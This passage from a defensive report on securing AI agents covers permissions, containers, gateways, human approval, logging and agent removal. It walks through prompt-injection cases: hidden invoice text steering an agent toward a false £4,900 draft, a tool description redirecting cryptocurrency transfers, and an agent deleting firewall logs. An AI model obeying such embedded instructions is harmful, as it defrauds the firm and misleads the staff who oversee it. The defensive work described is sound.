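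The narrower list of permissions makes more work for staff, because a clerk has to enter larger invoices by hand and someone has to deal with refused requests. A rare but legitimate task that never came up in the trial will also fail the first time. The firm should then decide whether to add the permission, and shouldn't let the agent grant it to itself.

Many accounts systems don't offer permissions this specific. If the only options are "read invoices" and "read and write invoices", the firm needs another way to separate permission to create a draft from permission to approve it.

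### Checking permission at every call

An agent that checks its permissions only at start-up can keep using access it should have lost. ASD's ACSC recommends checking identity and permission for each request at a central point, and issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them.

*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) defines the aim mathematically. Let *G* be the permissions granted to the agent, *T* those that the tool declares, and *E* those the agent can actually use during a call. Then *E* must stay within the overlap of the other two:

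*E* ⊆ *G* ∩ *T*

If the agent may read supplier records and create drafts, but calls a tool declared as read-only, it can't create anything during that call, even if someone has tampered with the tool. When an employee asks an agent to do something, the firm can also require *E* to stay within the employee's own permissions. That requirement would have stopped the person outside the IT group who got the update agent to delete the firewall logs.

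Checking each call wouldn't stop a stranger's email from misleading the invoice agent, because the agent would still be doing its regular job for the accounts department, and each call can be within its permissions and still be wrong. Checks also add a short delay. If the checking service breaks down, the firm has to choose between stopping the agent and letting it act unchecked. The agencies advise stopping it and asking a person.

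### Isolating files, processes and network connections

Phone apps have to declare whether they need the camera or the user's files, and the phone enforces the limits. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025), in *AgentBound*, built a similar system for local MCP servers:

1. Each server comes with a manifest, a list of the general capabilities it needs, such as reading files or connecting to the internet. An AI agent can draft the list from the source code.
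2. When the server starts, the user turns each capability into a specific permission, such as one folder or one web address.
3. The system runs the server in a container that holds only those folders and settings.
4. A firewall in the container blocks every network destination that isn't on the list.

In a demonstration, a hostile server tried to steal a login key. With the network blocked, it could read the key but not send it. With the file blocked too, it couldn't read the key at all. The researchers then tried 14 servers from two public collections:

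| Collection | Stopped | Depended on the attack | Got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four servers with known attacks | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Ten servers from a security challenge | 6 | 1 | 3 |

The system stopped servers that contacted an unlisted address or opened files they had no permission for. One of the attacks that got through used a server that provides the time. Its description included an instruction for the agent to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made with a different, legitimate tool. The legitimate tool still contacted its usual address but sent the cryptocurrency to a different recipient, so it broke no rule. The Hartley Paper fraud works in the same way, with a bank account in place of a cryptocurrency address.

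Fourteen servers are too few to give a reliable success rate. The researchers also wrote the ten challenge servers' manifests by hand during the tests, which may have made the rules stricter than those a busy firm would write.

Bühler and colleagues measured delay but not how many ordinary tasks the restrictions broke. The restrictions added up to about 0.4 seconds to starting a server and less than a thousandth of a second to each later operation. The best evidence on broken tasks comes from comparing AI-drafted manifests with ones that two researchers wrote by hand for 48 servers. The drafts left out 23 capabilities that the researchers had included, and the two versions differed in some way for 20 of the 48 servers. A server would fail when it tried to use a capability that its manifest left out.

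The researchers report that the drafts included 96% of the needed capabilities. If the 23 omissions were the other 4%, each server would have needed about 12 capabilities. But across all 296 servers, the four most common capabilities add up to fewer than three per server, so the drafts probably missed more than 4%. The headline accuracy of 80.9% comes from a separate check in which the researchers asked the developers of 96 servers to review the drafts. Only 21 gave a clear verdict, and 17 of them accepted the draft.

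The firm could run the PDF skill in a container with a read-only folder of published reports, a separate folder for the spreadsheets, and no internet access. The skill then couldn't reach the payroll or overwrite the original reports. The analyst would have to copy each report into the folder first, which would be a small daily annoyance.

The container has to hold the whole agent, not only `extract.py`. An agent running outside it could use its other tools to follow a hostile line in SKILL.md. But an agent usually needs the internet to reach its model, so the firm has to permit at least the model provider's address. An attacker with an account at the same provider might be able to receive stolen data there.

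A list of permitted destinations also fails when a listed site accepts uploads from anyone, as GitHub does. AgentBound installs the server's package before it turns on the network restrictions, so a hostile installation script could contact any address before then. The firm can avoid this by installing from the copies it has already approved. A flaw in the container software could let a program escape, so the firm has to keep that software up to date.

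None of this confines the invoice agent, because it runs on the vendor's servers. The firm can control what data the agent receives, but not where those servers send that data.

### A gateway between the agent and the accounts system

A gateway is a program that receives an agent's tool calls, checks them against rules, and passes on the ones it allows. The firm can use it to enforce limits that the accounts system doesn't offer. The gateway holds the accounts system's token, and the vendor receives only a token for the gateway. A thief who broke into the vendor could then do only what the gateway allows the agent to do.

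For the invoice agent, the gateway could offer three functions: find a supplier, compare bank details, and create a draft. Before creating a draft, it would check that the supplier exists, the invoice number is new, an open purchase order covers the amount, and the day's limit hasn't been reached. These checks are ordinary program rules, so nothing written in an email can override them.

The gateway should accept only fixed fields, such as a supplier number, an amount and a date. A hidden sentence doesn't fit in a date field, so it can't reach the firm's other agents through the draft. ASD's ACSC suggests dividing work between agents with separate roles, such as one that reads and one that acts. It also recommends an approved list of tools and versions, which a gateway can enforce for the analyst's MCP servers.

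Somebody has to build the gateway and update it whenever the accounts system changes. It also becomes a valuable target for attackers, because it may hold the tokens for many systems. It can monitor only the traffic that passes through it, so a script on the analyst's laptop that connects directly to a website would bypass it.

Some gateways also try to track confidential data from the tool that reads it to the tool that sends it out. Paraphrasing can defeat this tracking, just as it defeats filters that look for confidential text. A stricter gateway could block all sending once an agent has read anything confidential, but this would also block many legitimate messages.

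### Human approval and approval fatigue

Rules can't be used to check whether a cleaning company cleaned the office, so a person still has to approve payments, deletions and other actions that are hard to reverse. ASD's ACSC adds that the people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

Requiring people to approve an agent's actions works badly when the requests come too often. NIST's blog post compares the problem to attacks in which a thief with a stolen password sends login prompts to the victim's phone until the victim taps "approve". Users can likewise get into the habit of clicking "allow" when an agent asks constantly. NIST gives no figures for how often this happens.

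Older research on phones suggests that inattention is common. In 2012, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of participants paid attention to an Android app's permissions while installing it. A clerk whose job is to check invoices should pay more attention than someone installing a game, but she also sees hundreds of correct drafts for every false one.

The firm can measure how often its own clerk misses wrong drafts. With her knowledge, someone adds one wrong draft a week at an unpredictable time, records whether she catches it, and removes it before payment if she doesn't. If she catches all 20 in 20 weeks, the 95% upper bound on her miss rate is about 14%.

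Approval also takes some of the time the agent saves. At two minutes each, 500 drafts a month take about 17 hours. The firm could spend less time on small invoices that match a purchase order and more on unusual ones. It should confirm any change of bank details by calling the supplier on a number it already had. The blog post also mentions "flight plans", in which a person approves a series of actions in advance instead of one at a time.

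Attackers can misuse the approval screen too. MCP lets a server ask the user for more information during a task, and a hostile one could ask for a password. The protocol warns against using this feature to request sensitive information, and the firm should tell its staff never to enter a password there.

### What a hijacked invoice agent could still do

With the narrower permissions, the Hartley fraud fails because the agent can't edit bank details. A dishonest supplier still has a way in:

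1. The supplier sends an invoice for £4,900 for work it never did. Hidden text tells the agent to match it to an open purchase order for a different job.
2. The agent obeys and asks the gateway to create the draft.
3. The gateway finds a known supplier, a new invoice number, an open order and an amount under £5,000, so it creates the draft.
4. The clerk sees a draft that matches an order and approves it.
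5. The next payment run pays the supplier's genuine account.

Nothing in this sequence exceeds the agent's permissions. An old accounting control would stop the sequence at step 4 by requiring the employee who ordered the work to confirm that the supplier did it.

How much the firm could lose depends mainly on how reliably the clerk catches false invoices. Suppose an attacker keeps sending false invoices for £5,000, the clerk catches each with probability *c*, and the firm stops the agent the first time she does. If the attempts are independent, she approves an average of (1 − *c*) ÷ *c* false drafts before the agent is stopped.

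| Share of false drafts the clerk catches | Average number approved before the first catch | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | About £560 |
| 50% | 1 | £5,000 |
| 20% | 4 | £20,000 |

The calculation holds only if the firm stops the agent after one false draft. If the clerk only corrects each one and carries on, the losses continue. Without approval, the limits would let the agent create up to £200,000 of drafts a day. The firm could lower this amount with a monthly limit for each supplier.

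The hijacked agent could also leave out genuine invoices so that the firm pays late, or reveal anything it can read. The firm can't stop the vendor's servers from sending data elsewhere, so the narrower list hides bank details from the agent. This protection is incomplete because the invoices often show those details.

### What to log

After a false payment, the firm needs to know whether a person or the agent created the draft, and what prompted it. Booth and colleagues propose linking each action both to the agent's identity and to the person on whose authority it acted. They also want to track where the agent's inputs came from. For the false £4,900 invoice, a useful log entry would contain the following:

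| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who acted | The invoice agent's own account |
| On whose authority | The accounts manager, under the approval for routine invoices |
| What it read | The email's ID and sender, and a fingerprint of the PDF |
| What it requested | A draft for £4,900, with the supplier and order numbers |
| What the gateway decided | Allowed, and under which rule |
| Who approved it | The clerk's name, and how long the draft was open on her screen |
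| Versions | The agent and model versions, as stated by the vendor |
| Run number | The same number on every entry for this invoice |

An investigator can use the run number to trace the payment back to the PDF and find the hidden text. If the clerk had the draft open for only two seconds, the investigator can also infer from the log that she probably didn't read it.

The agent's own account of what it did can help, but it isn't reliable evidence, because the same prompt injection may have influenced it. ASD's ACSC advises comparing agents' reports with system logs, preventing agents from writing to the logs, and having a person review any request to delete logs before it goes ahead. Full logs take up a lot of space and contain confidential text, so the firm has to delete them after a set period and restrict who can read them.

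Someone also has to watch the logs, or at least set alerts. Refused requests are among the most useful signs. The invoice agent has no reason to change bank details, so a single attempt should pause it. The firm should set similar alerts for a login from an unfamiliar address and for a day with far more drafts than usual. An alert for every unusual invoice would go off so often that people would ignore it.

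### Removing an agent

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) comes from NIST and two US security agencies. It advises organisations to keep evidence, shut down the unwanted activity, and verify that containment works before letting an agent resume. The document is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, and it covers actions that nobody instructed, which leaves out prompt injection. The same order of work still suits a firm removing the invoice agent:

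1. **Revoke access.** Hold the next payment run. Cancel the agent's access and refresh tokens and disable its account. Then check that the old tokens no longer work, because some services accept a cancelled token until it expires.
2. **Stop its processes.** Ask the vendor to end any scheduled jobs. On a laptop, stop the program and look for anything that would restart it.
3. **Keep the evidence.** Copy the logs, the agent's saved memory and any files before deleting them.
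4. **Remove stored instructions.** Delete the agent's memory, its entries in settings files, every copy of the skill, any email forwarding rules it created, and any text it left in supplier notes.
5. **Replace exposed credentials.** Change every password and key the agent could read, including any in emails. Do this from a computer the agent never used.
6. **Check what it changed.** List everything the agent's account did since the last date the firm is sure of. Compare supplier records with a backup from before that date.
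7. **Tell the people affected.** These may include the vendor, suppliers and the bank.

Deleting the PDF skill's folder would complete only part of step 4. If the skill had run under the analyst's login, step 5 would cover everything she could access, including passwords saved in her browser. If it had run in the container, the firm would have far fewer credentials to replace.

The firm can rehearse the removal twice a year, taking half a day each time. Beforehand, someone creates a false draft, leaves a harmless sentence in a supplier's notes, and puts a fake key in an email. The team isn't told about these three items. It then receives an alert and has to remove the agent. The firm records how long the team takes to cut off access and how many of the items it finds. Someone then tries the old token, which should fail, and a clerk enters that day's invoices by hand to show that the firm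 can manage without the agent.

A good result might be cutting off the agent's access within 15 minutes. Even that can be too slow to prevent a theft, because the intruder at Cloudflare copied its support cases in just over three minutes. But removing the agent can still prevent the next theft, and it can stop a false invoice from being paid in Friday's payment run.

### Whether containment makes vetting unnecessary

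Scanners disagree, tests miss hidden triggers, and certificates may cover a different version of the product, so one could argue that the firm should stop trying to identify bad products and confine all of them instead. The argument is strongest for products like the PDF skill. If the skill ran in a container that held only published reports and had no internet access, even a password stealer would find no secrets there and could not send data out.

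In an invented example, the skill has a 2% chance of being malicious, and if malicious it would cost the firm £100,000 if nothing confined it. Confinement reduces the loss to £1,000 but fails 5% of the time. A half-hour check costs £20 in staff time and catches half of malicious skills, while a three-hour check costs £120 and catches 80%. The table shows the cost of each check plus the remaining expected loss.

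| | No check | Half-hour check | Three-hour check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not confined | £2,000 | £1,020 | £520 |
| Confined | £119 | £80 | £144 |

Confining the product saves far more than either check. Once it is confined, the three-hour check costs more than it saves, though the half-hour check is still worth doing. Different figures would change how much checking is worthwhile, but the firm can reasonably check a confined product less closely.

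The remaining £1,000 reflects harm that a container can't prevent. The skill could put wrong figures in a table, and the analyst might rely on them. A spreadsheet could also carry a prompt injection to the next agent that reads it. The firm also has to do some vetting to set up the container, because someone has to work out which folders and addresses the skill needs.

The argument fails for the invoice agent because the agent has to read confidential invoices on servers the firm doesn't control, and a false draft uses the same permission as a genuine one. The firm can't remove that permission and still have an invoice agent, so it has to judge whether the vendor protects its tokens and data, and whether the agent enters invoices correctly and resists hidden instructions.
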